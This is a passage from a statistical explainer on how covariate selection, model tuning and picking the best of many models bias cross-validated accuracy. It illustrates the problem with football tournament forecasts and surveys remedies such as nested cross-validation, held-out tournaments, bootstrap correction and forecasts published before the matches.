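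Researchers who design selection rules for forests have allowed for this bias. In *Random Forests: some methodological insights*, Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau (2008) use out-of-bag error to choose among lists of covariates, in the procedure that became VSURF. They recommend a test set or cross-validation for estimating prediction error, because their ranking and selection use the same observations. In *Variable selection from random forests*, Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés use out-of-bag error to select genes by backward elimination, but they report the error from a bootstrap of the complete procedure, which scores each case with forests whose fitting and covariate selection both excluded it.

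Besides cross-validation, Ambroise and McLachlan used a bootstrap estimate that combined the error on the samples left out of each resample with the error on the training data. They repeated the gene selection within every resample. On the colon data with shuffled labels, the bootstrap estimate was also between 40 and 45 percent. Left-out cases thus give a usable estimate if they are excluded from the selection as well as the fitting.

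Demircioğlu (2021) tested forests on covariates chosen by another method, using cross-validation instead of out-of-bag error. After backward elimination with a support vector machine, the forests showed almost no bias on average. On the prostate data, however, which had 7,105 covariates, selecting covariates before cross-validation raised the forests' AUC by 0.07. Demircioğlu reports that a bias of this size on these data corresponded to misclassifying 16 of 100 patients when selection came first and 33 when it was repeated in each fold. Across the ten data sets, the bias depended much more on the selection method than on the classifier.

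By contrast, *10.5 A Case Study*, from a book on feature selection, describes a researcher who used models with covariate selection built into the fitting. The data had 75 samples from each of two classes and about 10,000 covariates, and the researcher hoped for at least 80 percent accuracy. A penalised regression and a random forest reached just under 60 percent in tenfold cross-validation, which refitted the model, and so repeated the selection, in each fold.

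Out-of-bag error can also be too high. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found that it can exceed the true error for outcomes with two classes, especially when the classes are equally common and there are few observations and many covariates. In an extreme case, a forecaster has five wins, five losses and no useful covariates. Leaving out a win leaves four wins and five losses, so a model that predicts the more common result wrongly predicts a loss. Leaving out a loss has the opposite effect, so the model is wrong for every match left out. A forecaster cannot rely on this overestimation to cancel feature-selection bias, because the two have different causes and need not be the same size.

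### Selection without the outcomes

Some selection rules don't use the outcomes. For example, a forecaster might drop covariates that hardly vary, or keep only one of two nearly identical ratings. Such rules cannot favour a covariate for happening to match the goals scored, so they avoid the cause of the 3 percent error. According to a leading textbook, they can therefore be applied before cross-validation.

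Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that choosing covariates on the whole data set can bias cross-validation even when the choice ignores the outcome. In one simulation, they kept the 10 of 100 covariates with the highest variance over the whole data set, then fitted a linear regression. Cross-validation overstated the model's error on new cases. Selecting by variance favours covariates that happen to vary widely in the cases at hand, including the held-out ones. New cases are less extreme on those covariates, so a linear model with imprecise coefficients predicts them more accurately than the held-out cases.

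The bias can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose a forecaster predicts an outcome from the coach's nationality alone. There are 20 equally common nationalities, each with a fixed outcome, and these 20 outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster has 21 observations, groups every nationality that occurs only once as "rare", and predicts 0 for that group.

A held-out observation counts towards its own nationality's total, so it falls in the rare group only if none of the other 20 observations has the same nationality. The chance of this is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. A new case does not count towards the total, so it falls in the rare group if its nationality occurs fewer than twice among the 21 observations. The chance of this is 72 percent. Predictions are exact outside the rare group and have a mean squared error of 1 inside it. Leave-one-out cross-validation therefore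 estimates an error of 0.36, half the true error of 0.72, even though the grouping did not use the outcomes.

Moscovich and Rosset also reviewed a year and a half of articles in *Science*. Of the 20 that used cross-validated predictions, seven had first processed the whole data set without using the outcomes. The review does not establish how much this changed the articles' results, and Moscovich and Rosset say the effect in practice needs more research.

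Choosing covariates without using the outcomes causes no bias if the forecaster fixes the list before seeing any of the data. It causes almost none if the rule would choose the same covariates from nearly any sample. Moscovich and Rosset demonstrated this with 82 chemical properties of superconductors, measured on very different scales. They repeatedly drew 20 chemicals at random and kept the ten properties with the highest variance, which were the same ten in 995 of 1,000 draws. In their simulations, the bias also vanished as the number of cases grew and the number of covariates stayed fixed, though they constructed an artificial rule for which the bias never vanishes.

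A football forecaster can probably drop one of two ratings safely because they correlate at 0.98, since leaving out any one tournament would hardly change the correlation. But the choice of which rating to drop must also ignore the outcomes. The football forecasters chose among their three squad ratings by how well each one predicted, so their choice did not meet this condition.

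## The size of the bias with twenty covariates and 195 matches

With 5,000 noise covariates and 50 cases, choosing covariates before cross-validation can make a true error of 50 percent look like 3 percent. The football forecasters had only 21 covariates and 195 matches, so the bias in their results must have been far smaller. But the improvements they reported were also small, and a bias of one or two percent could account for them.

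### The best of several noise covariates

Suppose an outcome has mean 0 and variance 1. A forecaster who predicts 0 for every case has a mean squared error of 1. To improve on this, the forecaster considers *m* covariates, all independent noise, and fits a regression on the one with the strongest sample correlation *r* with the outcome. Let *c* = *nr*², where *n* is the number of cases.

If the forecaster picks a noise covariate without looking at the outcomes, *c* averages about 1. For the best of *m*, it behaves like the largest of *m* squared draws from a standard normal distribution. That averages 1.6 for two candidates, 4.2 for 13 and 5.0 for 21. The regression then has three different errors:

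1. On the cases used to fit it, it explains a share *r*² of the variance, so the error is 1 − *c*/*n*.
2. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives a slightly higher figure, because each case pulls the fitted slope towards itself. Leaving the case out increases its prediction error by a factor of about 1 + 1/*n*, and the squared error by about 1 + 2/*n*. The estimate is therefore about 1 − (*c* − 2)/*n*.
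3. On new cases the covariate is useless, but the forecaster still multiplies it by a slope of about *r*. This adds *r*² to the error, which becomes 1 + *c*/*n*.

The bias is the second error minus the third:

$$\left(1-\frac{c-2}{n}\right)-\left(1+\frac{c}{n}\right)=-\frac{2(c-1)}{n}.$$

For a covariate chosen without using the outcomes, *c* averages 1, both errors are 1 + 1/*n*, and there is no bias. For the best of 13 on 195 cases, with *c* rounded to 4, the covariate appears to lower the error by 2/195, or 1.0 percent, but actually raises it by 4/195, or 2.1 percent. A sample correlation of only 0.14 is enough to produce this discrepancy. Leaving out a fifth of the cases at a time, roughly as the football forecasters did, changes the 2 in the second error to 2.25 and the apparent gain to 0.9 percent.

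These figures are close to an upper bound for one noise covariate in a linear regression. Picking one of the 13 any other way, such as by a forest's importance ranking, gives a smaller *c* on average, as does correlation among the candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from 13 to 1,000 raises *c* only from 4.2 to about 12. The number of cases has a larger effect on the bias. With 50 cases and 5,000 candidates, *c* is about 13, but the bias from a single covariate is about half the variance of the outcome.

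The formula agrees with a more general theory in Tibshirani's *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), which measures how flexible a fitting procedure is by its degrees of freedom. For an ordinary regression on a fixed list of covariates, this is the number of coefficients. The more degrees of freedom a procedure has, the further its error on the fitting data falls below its error on new outcomes. Tibshirani cites Ye's result that when every covariate is noise and none are correlated, choosing the best one uses *c* degrees of freedom on average, although the final model has only one coefficient. Leave-one-out cross-validation after the selection accounts for that coefficient but misses the other *c* − 1 degrees of freedom, which Tibshirani attributes to the search.

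A model chosen by searching can use many more degrees of freedom than its number of covariates suggests. In a simulation with 20 observations and ten correlated covariates, Tibshirani found that the best subset used about nine degrees of freedom when it contained slightly fewer than three covariates on average. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, show that searching also adds many degrees of freedom to regression trees. The lasso's degrees of freedom, by contrast, equal the average number of covariates it keeps, because shrinking their coefficients offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. But this holds only when the lasso does all the selecting, and the football forecasters gave it a list that a forest had already shortened.

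### Comparison with the reported gains

Cutting the list from 21 covariates to eight lowered the RPS by 0.9 percent for the tuned forest and by 1.5 percent for the lasso. The best of 13 noise covariates would appear to lower the squared error by 1.0 percent, so chance alone can produce gains of about this size.

The comparison is rough. The RPS also uses squared errors, but of probabilities, so a percentage change in one measure need not equal a percentage change in the other. The formula also assumes independent cases, whereas a team's matches in one tournament share its covariates and some of its luck. If the football data are equivalent to between 96 and 300 independent rows, the apparent gain with *c* = 4 is between 2.1 and 0.7 percent.

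The largest difference is that the formula describes adding one covariate, while the forecasters removed 13. Suppose that seven of 21 covariates are strongly informative, the other 14 are noise, and the forecaster uses ordinary linear regression. Cutting to eight then keeps the seven informative covariates and the noise covariate that best fits what they leave unexplained. For that noise covariate, *c* is about 4.3. The table compares the error of the eight-covariate model with that of a model containing only the seven.

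| Covariates in the model | Apparent change in error | True change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Seven informative | 0 | 0 |
| Seven informative and the best of 14 noise covariates | −1.2% | +2.2% |
| All 21 | +7.2% | +7.2% |

Cutting the covariates from 21 to eight appears to lower the error by 8.4 percentage points but actually lowers it by 5.0. The true gain should be smaller than in this example with a forest or a lasso, because both already limit the influence of noise covariates.

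Groll and colleagues report a gain of 0.9 or 1.5 percent, but a bias of the same size is plausible. The shorter list may therefore predict better, about equally well or slightly worse, and neither the reported gain nor this calculation shows which.

### When the bias is close to zero

In the example with seven informative covariates, all of the bias comes from the eighth place on the list. The seven would make the list in almost any sample, so their selection doesn't depend on the noise in this one. If there were eight strong covariates instead, the forecaster would choose the same eight whichever tournament was left out, so repeating the selection in each round of cross-validation would change nothing. The estimated gain from removing 13 noise covariates, 13/195 or 6.7 percent, would then be correct on average. The bias comes from covariates so near the cutoff that slightly different data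 would have changed whether they were selected.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, simulated a similar problem. They compared a model without covariates to a set of models with one covariate each, on 100 observations, and chose the model with the best leave-one-out score. At most one covariate was informative. With only two models to choose from, the bias was negligible. With 100 models, it was a concern when the informative covariate had a coefficient below about 0.3, or 9 percent of the variance explained. Above that, the model with the informative covariate consistently had the best score, and the bias disappeared.

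Choosing the wrong model did little harm to the predictions in this simulation, even when the chosen model's score was clearly too good. So a forecaster can choose a usable list of covariates and still report a misleading accuracy for it.

The football data allow a partial check. The forecasters' 2021 ranking pointed to the same eight covariates and used only the four tournaments that they trained on to predict the 2020 championship. If they would also have cut the list after those eight, choosing the covariates anew for that round would have given the same models, so the scores on its 51 matches would contain little or no bias from the choice of covariates. No such check is available for the other 144 matches, and a forest trained without the 2004 or 2008 tournament might have ranked the borderline covariates differently.

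### Sampling error of the scores

Even without any bias, 195 matches give only a rough estimate of accuracy. The combined model predicted 96 of them correctly, which, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 42 to 56 percent. Dependence between matches in the same tournament could widen this range.

This standard error does not apply to the difference between two models tested on the same matches. An upset tends to hurt both models, so much of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the matches that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in the number of correct predictions. If there are 11 such matches and the models are equally good, the difference has a standard error of √11, or about 3.3 matches, compared with about ten if the two scores are treated as independent.

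The bookmakers predicted 101 outcomes correctly and the combined model 96. The evidence for the bookmakers would be strongest if there were only five matches that one predicted correctly and the other did not, and the bookmakers were right in all five. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25 percent of the time. With more such matches, a lead of five would be even less surprising. These totals therefore cannot establish at the 5 percent level that the bookmakers are better, let alone that one list of covariates is better than another because it gave one more correct prediction.

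For the RPS, the forecaster can subtract one model's score from the other's in every match and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √195. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) recommends the same kind of paired calculation. Looking at the individual differences is also useful. In one of the paper's examples, the gap between two models came from 10 to 15 cases that the weaker model predicted badly.

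The average scores alone don't determine the paired standard error, but an example gives an idea of its size. Suppose one forecast gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for a win, draw and loss, and another gives 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. If the first forecast's probabilities are correct, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0125 per match. Over 195 independent matches, the standard error would be 0.0009, and the tuned forest's gain of 0.0019 would be about two standard errors. If the forecasts differed by twice as much, the gain would be about one standard error.

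Such a standard error may still be too small. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, 2020) shows that the usual estimate is unreliable when two models make similar predictions and when there are few data. Both conditions apply to the football models. A paired test also cannot detect selection bias. If the evaluation matches influenced the choice of covariates, the bias is part of the difference being tested and can make a useless change look significant.

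### Picking the best of many models

A forecaster who tries several models and reports the score of the best one adds a second bias, even if each model's own score is unbiased. The model with the best score is usually both good and lucky on those matches. This happened to some extent in the football study, where the forecasters scored 231 combinations of weights, chose the best, and reported that same score.

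If the 231 combinations were equally good models with unrelated errors, the best one's measured success rate would exceed its true rate by nearly three standard errors, which is about ten percentage points, or roughly 20 extra correct predictions. The actual bias must be much smaller, because the combinations are mixtures of the same three forecasts and agree on nearly every match. The winning combination scored almost the same as the forest alone, so skipping the search would hardly have changed the reported accuracy.

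Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this bias for models that differ more. Their 124 variants combined ten classification methods with various tuning parameters, numbers of genes and gene-selection rules. They applied each variant to the colon data that Ambroise and McLachlan had used and to prostate cancer data with 102 samples and 5,908 genes. They shuffled the class labels 20 times, so that no gene was informative, and estimated each variant's error by fivefold cross-validation. The table shows how the lowest error fell as they allowed more choices. Each figure after the first row is the median over the 20 shuffles.

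| What the researcher chooses by its error | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (median of all variants) | 43% | 52% |
| Method and tuning parameters | 34% | 46% |
| Also the number of genes | 33% | 44% |
| Also the rule for selecting genes | 31% | 41% |

A researcher who tried all 124 variants and reported the best would typically claim an error of 31 percent on colon data that contain no information, whereas always guessing the more common class would give 35 percent. In both data sets, choosing only the method and its tuning parameters produced more than half of the bias. Boulesteix and Strobl conclude that the choice of method contributes most of the bias.

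They also reduced the real data sets, with their true labels, to as little as 60 percent of their size. The lowest error stayed at 12 to 13 percent for colon and 5 to 6 percent for prostate. Each variant predicts worse with fewer samples, but its estimated error also varies more, which lowers the smallest of the 124 estimates. The two effects roughly cancelled, so a researcher who looked only at the best result would not notice that the predictions had become worse.

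These data sets have far more covariates than cases. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, include a simulation closer to the football data, with 400 cases, 100 noise covariates and two equally common classes. They tuned five classifiers by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error each one reached. The average for each classifier was between 47.3 and 50.3 percent, while the true error was 50 percent. They conclude that the bias matters only when covariates greatly outnumber cases. That is reasonable for judging whether a classifier works at all. But the largest bias in this simulation, 2.7 percentage points, would be about five matches out of 195, and the football models with 21 and eight covariates differed by at most two matches.

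The bias is largest when the competing models are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that true differences between the models can only reduce the expected amount by which the winning score exceeds the best model's true score. Once one model is clearly ahead, further observations add almost nothing to the bias. Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) show the same pattern, and also show that an aggressive correction can make a near-tied winner look worse than it is.

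The bias in the average score from choosing among equally good models shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so four times as many matches would halve it. The bias from a single noise covariate shrinks faster, because its fitted coefficient also approaches zero, and four times as many matches would cut it to a quarter. With 780 matches, the bias from choosing among equally good models could therefore become the larger of the two.

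The number of models compared also depends on how the forecaster searches. Forward selection from 21 covariates compares up to 231 models. Choosing only where to cut a fixed ranking compares at most 22, including the model with no covariates. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) finds considerably less overfitting when cross-validation decides only the number of covariates, because fewer models are compared. The football forecasters compared only two cutoffs, but they had produced the ranking from the same matches.

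A biased score can still lead to a good choice. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, chose among 12 algorithms on 115 data sets, once by the score each reached during tuning and once by its score on data not used for tuning. The two procedures picked the same algorithm 62 percent of the time, and when they differed, the loss of accuracy was usually too small to matter. But gradient boosting, which had the most settings to tune, ranked first by the biased scores and third by the unbiased ones. Wainer and Cawley therefore limit their advice to people who need a good model, and exclude researchers who want to show that one method is better than another.

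Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs to see how often the final configuration did worse on test data than one that had led earlier in the search. Among the runs where tuning could bring a noticeable improvement, about 60 percent ended with a configuration at least as good as any earlier leader. In about 10 percent, the final configuration was worse than the one the search had started from. They consider small data sets a particular concern.

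## Evaluating a forecast after selection

A forecaster can choose covariates and estimate accuracy from the same past tournaments by repeating the choice for each tournament left out. Statisticians call this nested cross-validation because each round contains its own selection and tuning. The alternatives are to set one tournament aside until all other work is finished, to estimate the bias and subtract it, or to publish a forecast and wait for the results.

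### Nested cross-validation with five tournaments

For the European championships from 2004 to 2020, the procedure would be:

1. Set one tournament aside, for example 2016.
2. Grow a forest on the other four and compute the importance of every candidate covariate.
3. Choose covariates with a rule written down in advance, such as a permutation test at the 5 percent level.
4. Tune mtry, the lasso penalty and any other settings by cross-validation within the four tournaments.
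5. Fit the model to the four tournaments.
6. Predict the matches of 2016 and record the scores.
7. Do the same for each of the other tournaments, and average the scores over all 195 matches.

To make the actual forecast, the forecaster runs steps 2 to 5 once more on all five tournaments.

Groll and colleagues carried out steps 2 and 3 only once, on all five tournaments. Repeating the importance ranking would have taken just five more forests. They also chose the weights of their combined model from the final scores, but that choice belongs in step 4.

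The tuning scores in step 4 may be too good, because all four training tournaments influenced the choice of covariates. This can lead to a poor value of mtry, but it does not bias the final estimate, because steps 2 to 5 do not depend on the 2016 results.

A program cannot repeat a cut made by eye. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that when selection happens outside the resampling, the resampling cannot measure its effect. The forecaster could inspect five bar plots, one for each set of four tournaments, but they have already seen the plot for all five tournaments and would expect a gap after the eighth bar. A colleague who had not seen that plot could mark the cuts instead, though this would test the colleague's judgement rather than the forecaster's. The forecaster could also replace the judgement with a formula, such as cutting at the widest gap between the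 fifth and twelfth bars, and the nested score would then apply to the formula.

### Five lists of covariates

The five rounds may choose five different lists, so the nested score evaluates the procedure, not any one list. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about models for classifying patients. The models built during cross-validation serve only to estimate the error, and the model to use and report is the one built from all the data.

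Comparing the lists shows how much the choice of covariates depends on which tournaments are in the data. If seven covariates appear in all five lists, national wealth in three and the coach's age in two, the forecaster should not draw conclusions about football from which covariate takes the eighth place. If all five lists matched the list from the full data, the ordinary cross-validated score would need no correction for the choice of covariates. Some agreement is inevitable, however, because any two rounds share three of their four training tournaments.

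### Two tests of nested cross-validation

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated data sets of 40 samples in two equal classes, with 6,000 noise covariates. The true error of any classifier was therefore 50 percent. They tuned two classifiers by picking the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, and compared that error with the error on 20,000 new samples.

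| Classifier | Lowest cross-validated error, average | True error | Data sets with an estimate more than 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25% |

The shrunken centroids method pulls each class's average profile towards the overall average, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearest profile. Its only tuned setting controls how far the class averages move. For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon chose the best three covariates again in every round, so the bias came entirely from tuning two other settings.

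Nested cross-validation raised the error estimate for shrunken centroids from 37.8 to 54.2 percent. In a second simulation, with ten informative covariates, it estimated the support vector machine's error at 35.3 percent, when the true error was 32.0 percent. Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain the second overestimate, but in the first simulation every covariate was noise, so the true error was 50 percent at any sample size. The first overestimate more likely arose because leaving out one sample puts its class in the minority in the training set, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class.

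The bias from tuning is usually smaller on real data. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared tuning a classifier's two settings once on all the data with tuning them separately within each fold of a tenfold cross-validation. Tuning once gave the lower error estimate on all 13 benchmark data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The median difference was 0.2 points, which would be less than half a match out of 195, and the largest would be about two matches.

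Cawley and Talbot found that such a bias need not cancel when every model has it. They examined the common shortcut of tuning on the first five random splits of a data set and then using the median settings for every split, including those five. On heart disease data, the shortcut lowered one classifier's error by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. Three properly tuned classifiers had average ranks of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 over the 13 data sets. When Cawley and Talbot used the shortcut for just one of the three, its average rank was 1.2 against 2.4 for each of the others, a statistically significant lead that came only from the evaluation method. The football forecasters' comparison of a lasso, a forest and XGBoost could be biased in the same way, because a shared list of covariates may inflate the measured accuracy of some models more than that of others.

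### The cost with few matches

Each round of nested cross-validation chooses covariates and fits the model on only 144 or 164 matches, whereas the final forecast uses 195. With less data, the procedure is more likely to drop a useful covariate, so the nested score tends to slightly understate how well the final forecast performs.

This error and selection bias have opposite signs, but a forecaster cannot rely on them to cancel. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of predicting chemical properties, selected models by cross-validation and varied the share of cases left out. The selected model's error estimate was too low with 40 percent left out and too high with 80 percent. The estimate must be right at some share in between, but that share depends on the data, the modelling technique and the number of models compared.

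The nested score is also noisy. *Estimating misclassification error* reports that repeating cross-validation 10 to 30 times with different random folds is generally accepted practice. The football forecaster cannot do this, because five tournaments form five folds in only one way. The spread of the five tournament scores is also an unreliable guide to the uncertainty. *Validating the validation* cites simulations in which the standard error calculated across folds considerably understated the actual error.

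Tournaments also differ in how hard they are to forecast, which may be why the bookmakers scored better in 2020. Comparing a model with the bookmakers within each tournament removes much of this variation.

### Holding out one tournament

The forecaster could instead set aside the 2020 championship, select the covariates and fit the model using only the four earlier ones, and test the finished model once on 2020. This works even if the forecaster chooses the importance cutoff by eye, because the forecaster chooses it only once and before the test. The test is valid only if memories of the 2020 tournament don't influence the choices and the forecaster doesn't revise the covariate list after seeing the score.

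*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* describes separate test data as ideal if the training and test samples are both large and diverse. A single championship is neither large nor diverse. A success rate near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points over 51 matches, compared with 3.6 over all 195. If a typical match has outcome probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean RPS over 51 matches has a standard error of about 0.017, several times the differences between the football models.

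A basketball forecast shows how coarse such a test can be. In *NCAA Bracket Prediction Using Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion Analysis*, Wu, Smith and colleagues (2026) chose 26 of 44 covariates by recursive elimination with a random forest. They used US college tournaments up to 2022 and tested a combination of five models on the 2024 tournament. They report that it predicted 74.60 percent of games correctly, against 73.02 percent for the best of ten public ranking systems, which is a difference of one game out of 63 (47 correct against 46).

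### Subtracting the optimism

A bootstrap correction keeps all the data for building the model and estimates how much its apparent accuracy overstates the truth:

1. Run the complete procedure, including the choice of covariates, on all the data, and measure the error on the same data.
2. Draw a resample with replacement and run the complete procedure on it.
3. Measure the new model's error on the resample and on the original data. The difference is an estimate of the optimism.
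4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times, and add the average optimism to the error from step 1.

Suppose the model has an RPS of 0.190 on its training data, and models built on resamples average 0.186 on their resamples and 0.199 on the original data. The optimism is then 0.199 − 0.186 = 0.013, and the corrected RPS is 0.190 + 0.013 = 0.203.

The correction is too small for methods that fit their training data very closely, because each resample contains about 63 percent of the original observations. For example, if the nearest-neighbour rule is applied to two equal classes with noise covariates, its error on its own training data is zero, since each case is most similar to itself. A model built on a resample correctly classifies the 63 percent of the original data that it was trained on and misclassifies half of the rest, so its error on the original data is 18 percent. The corrected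 estimate is therefore 18 percent, although the true error is 50 percent. The correction is safer for a lasso or an ordinary regression than for a forest of large trees.

With football data, the forecaster should resample whole tournaments, so that a team's matches stay together. A resample of five tournaments contains only 3.4 different tournaments on average, so the covariate choices in step 2 are less reliable than the original choice.

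Bootstrap cross-validation cross-validates within each bootstrap resample, so copies of one observation can fall in both the training and test parts. *Estimating misclassification error* found that the method's error estimates were consistently too low, sometimes substantially, and recommends ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation.

### Time order

Leave-one-tournament-out cross-validation predicts the 2004 championship from those of 2008 to 2020, which had not yet been played. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) rejects ordinary cross-validation for this reason. It uses walk-forward validation, in which a model predicts each day's outcome after training only on earlier days. The table compares the two approaches for the football data.

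| Tournament predicted | Matches | Training matches, leaving one tournament out | Training matches, forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 31 | 164 | 0 |
| 2008 | 31 | 164 | 31 |
| 2012 | 31 | 164 | 62 |
| 2016 | 51 | 144 | 93 |
| 2020 | 51 | 144 | 144 |

Time order matters most when neighbouring observations are closely related. In daily data on protests, tomorrow's events may reveal a lot about today's. Championships are four years apart, and the forecasters recorded most of the covariates before each one. Some overlap remains because the historic abilities for 2008 include the results of 2004, but the model uses these abilities only to estimate how a difference in ability affects the number of goals.

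A change in the relation between covariates and goals is probably a bigger concern. If bookmakers' odds became more accurate over the years, a model trained on later tournaments would give them too much weight when predicting 2004, and the average over all five tournaments would be a poor guide to 2024. Forward-only evaluation would show how well the procedure predicts after such a change, but with much less data for training and testing. If the forecaster requires at least two training tournaments, only 133 matches remain for testing, and the model that predicts 2012 is fitted to only 62.

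The two approaches use the same training data for the 2020 championship, so a forecaster can report that tournament's score separately as a forward test. In the football study, however, the 2020 results had also influenced the choice of covariates. Evaluating the tournaments in chronological order removes this influence only if the forecaster also chooses the covariates using earlier tournaments alone.

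### A misused cross-validation

Tests on later data can expose errors that the original evaluation hid. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest predicted the onset of civil wars better than logistic regression. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, fitted the same kind of forest to data from 1945 to 1989 and tested it on data from 1990 to 2000. They measured accuracy by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect forecast has a PR-AUC of 1, and a useless one has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of onsets in the data. The forest scored 0.43 when evaluated as in the original study and 0.07 on the later data.

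Muchlinski and colleagues used cross-validation to tune the forest and then, according to Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, reported the best model's score on its own training data. They also balanced the data by discarding most of the cases without an onset. To test the effect of balancing, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg simulated 2,000 cases, 5 percent of them events, with 90 noise covariates. Cross-validation gave a PR-AUC near the true 0.05 when they balanced only the training parts, but a much higher one when they balanced all the data before splitting it. In a balanced test part, half the cases are events, so even a useless forecast scores about 0.5.

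The original study also reported a test on independent data, but Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found that the new data lacked some of the model's covariates, so the model could not have made predictions for them. The published code instead drew 737 probabilities at random from the predictions for the training data and assigned them to the new cases.

The faults here were in tuning, balancing and testing rather than in the choice of covariates, but they were just as hard to spot. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found them only by comparing the article with its code. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* later examined civil war prediction more widely. Every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage, and none of the errors could be detected from the papers alone.

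### Forecasts published before the tournament

The results of an unplayed tournament cannot influence the choice of covariates, the tuning or the weights, so a forecast published before the opening match is the cleanest test of a procedure, including any cutoff chosen by eye. However, if the forecaster estimates the forecast's accuracy from past tournaments, that estimate can still contain selection bias, as it may in the 2024 study.

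The football forecasters' predictions for the 2018 World Cup allow a direct comparison of past and future accuracy. Groll and colleagues dated their paper 8 June 2018, six days before the first match. They had evaluated their methods on the World Cups from 2002 to 2014 by leaving out one tournament at a time. Their main model was a "hybrid" forest, which adds a team strength estimated from past international matches to the other covariates. In the slides for a talk, Groll (2023), in *A hybrid random forest approach for modeling and prediction*, gives the scores for both periods:

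| Method | RPS, 2002–2014 | RPS, 2018 | Correct outcomes, 2018 (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid forest | 0.187 | 0.188 | 39 |
| Forest | 0.192 | 0.191 | 39 |
| Team strengths alone | 0.190 | 0.197 | 37 |
| Hybrid lasso | 0.194 | 0.201 | 39 |
| Lasso | 0.198 | 0.207 | 35 |
| Bookmakers | 0.188 | 0.194 | 36 |

The hybrid forest's score hardly changed, although the bookmakers' score rose by 0.006, which suggests that the 2018 matches were harder to predict. There is no sign that cross-validation had overstated the forest's accuracy. But this model had kept covariates of very low importance, such as the coach's nationality, so the result supports the forest but not dropping covariates below a visible gap in importance.

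Groll, Ley and colleagues (2019) conclude in *A hybrid random forest to predict soccer matches in international tournaments* that the hybrid forest "clearly outperforms" all the other methods, including the betting odds. That claim is too strong for 64 matches. The forest's score was better than the bookmakers' by 0.006, but the standard error of that difference would be about 0.005 if their probabilities of a win typically differed by six percentage points.

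It is also unclear which version of the model produced these scores. The slides give Spain a 17.8 percent pre-tournament chance of winning the title, whereas the journal article gives 13.7 percent. Both versions may have used only information from before the first match, but a forecaster who revises a model after the tournament has seen the results. Scoring the exact probabilities published before the tournament avoids this problem.

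### One winner and many matches

In 2024 the group's model made France the favourite, with a 19.2 percent chance of the title, but Spain won. City AM's *Battle of the supercomputers* reports that the sports data company Opta had also favoured the wrong team, with England first at 19.9 percent and Spain fourth at 9.6 percent. In 2026 the group's model made Spain the favourite at 14.5 percent, and Spain won the World Cup.

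Neither result is strong evidence about the model. The model's figures implied a 28 percent chance that exactly one of the two favourites would win. If each favourite's true chance had been half as high, that probability would still have been 15 percent, so the record favours the model's figures over the halved ones by less than two to one. In 2026, the forecast put England and France only 2.1 percentage points behind Spain, so a title for either would have fit it almost as well.

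Evaluating a forecaster by counting how often its favourite wins is slow, because it would take roughly 70 tournaments to distinguish reliably between a 20 percent success rate and a 10 percent one. The University of Innsbruck mentions that the forecasting team's favourite won the World Cup in 2010, the European championship in 2012 and the women's World Cup in 2019, but this means little without the number of misses. Groll says there that he is more interested in whether, on average, many of the teams predicted to go far actually do.

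Individual matches provide more evidence. Zeileis (2024), in *Evaluation of the UEFA Euro 2024 group stage forecast*, compared the forecast with the 36 group matches, sorted by how many more goals the model expected from the stronger team:

| Predicted lead in goals | Matches | Stronger team won | Draw | Stronger team lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
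| 1 to 2 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The stronger team won 18 of the 36 matches. This kind of model hardly ever gives a draw the highest probability, so the classification rate was about 50 percent, close to the combined model's 49 percent in cross-validation. The standard error is 8 percentage points, so the result rules out a large drop in accuracy but not a bias of a few points.

The table also shows 14 draws, more than Zeileis expected, which could not be learned from the champion's name alone. If each match had a 25 percent chance of ending level, 14 or more draws would occur about 5 percent of the time. The high count could be luck, or the model may give draws too little probability in group matches. The classification rate would hardly reflect such a fault, but the RPS over all 51 matches would account for it, as would the RPS over the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup.

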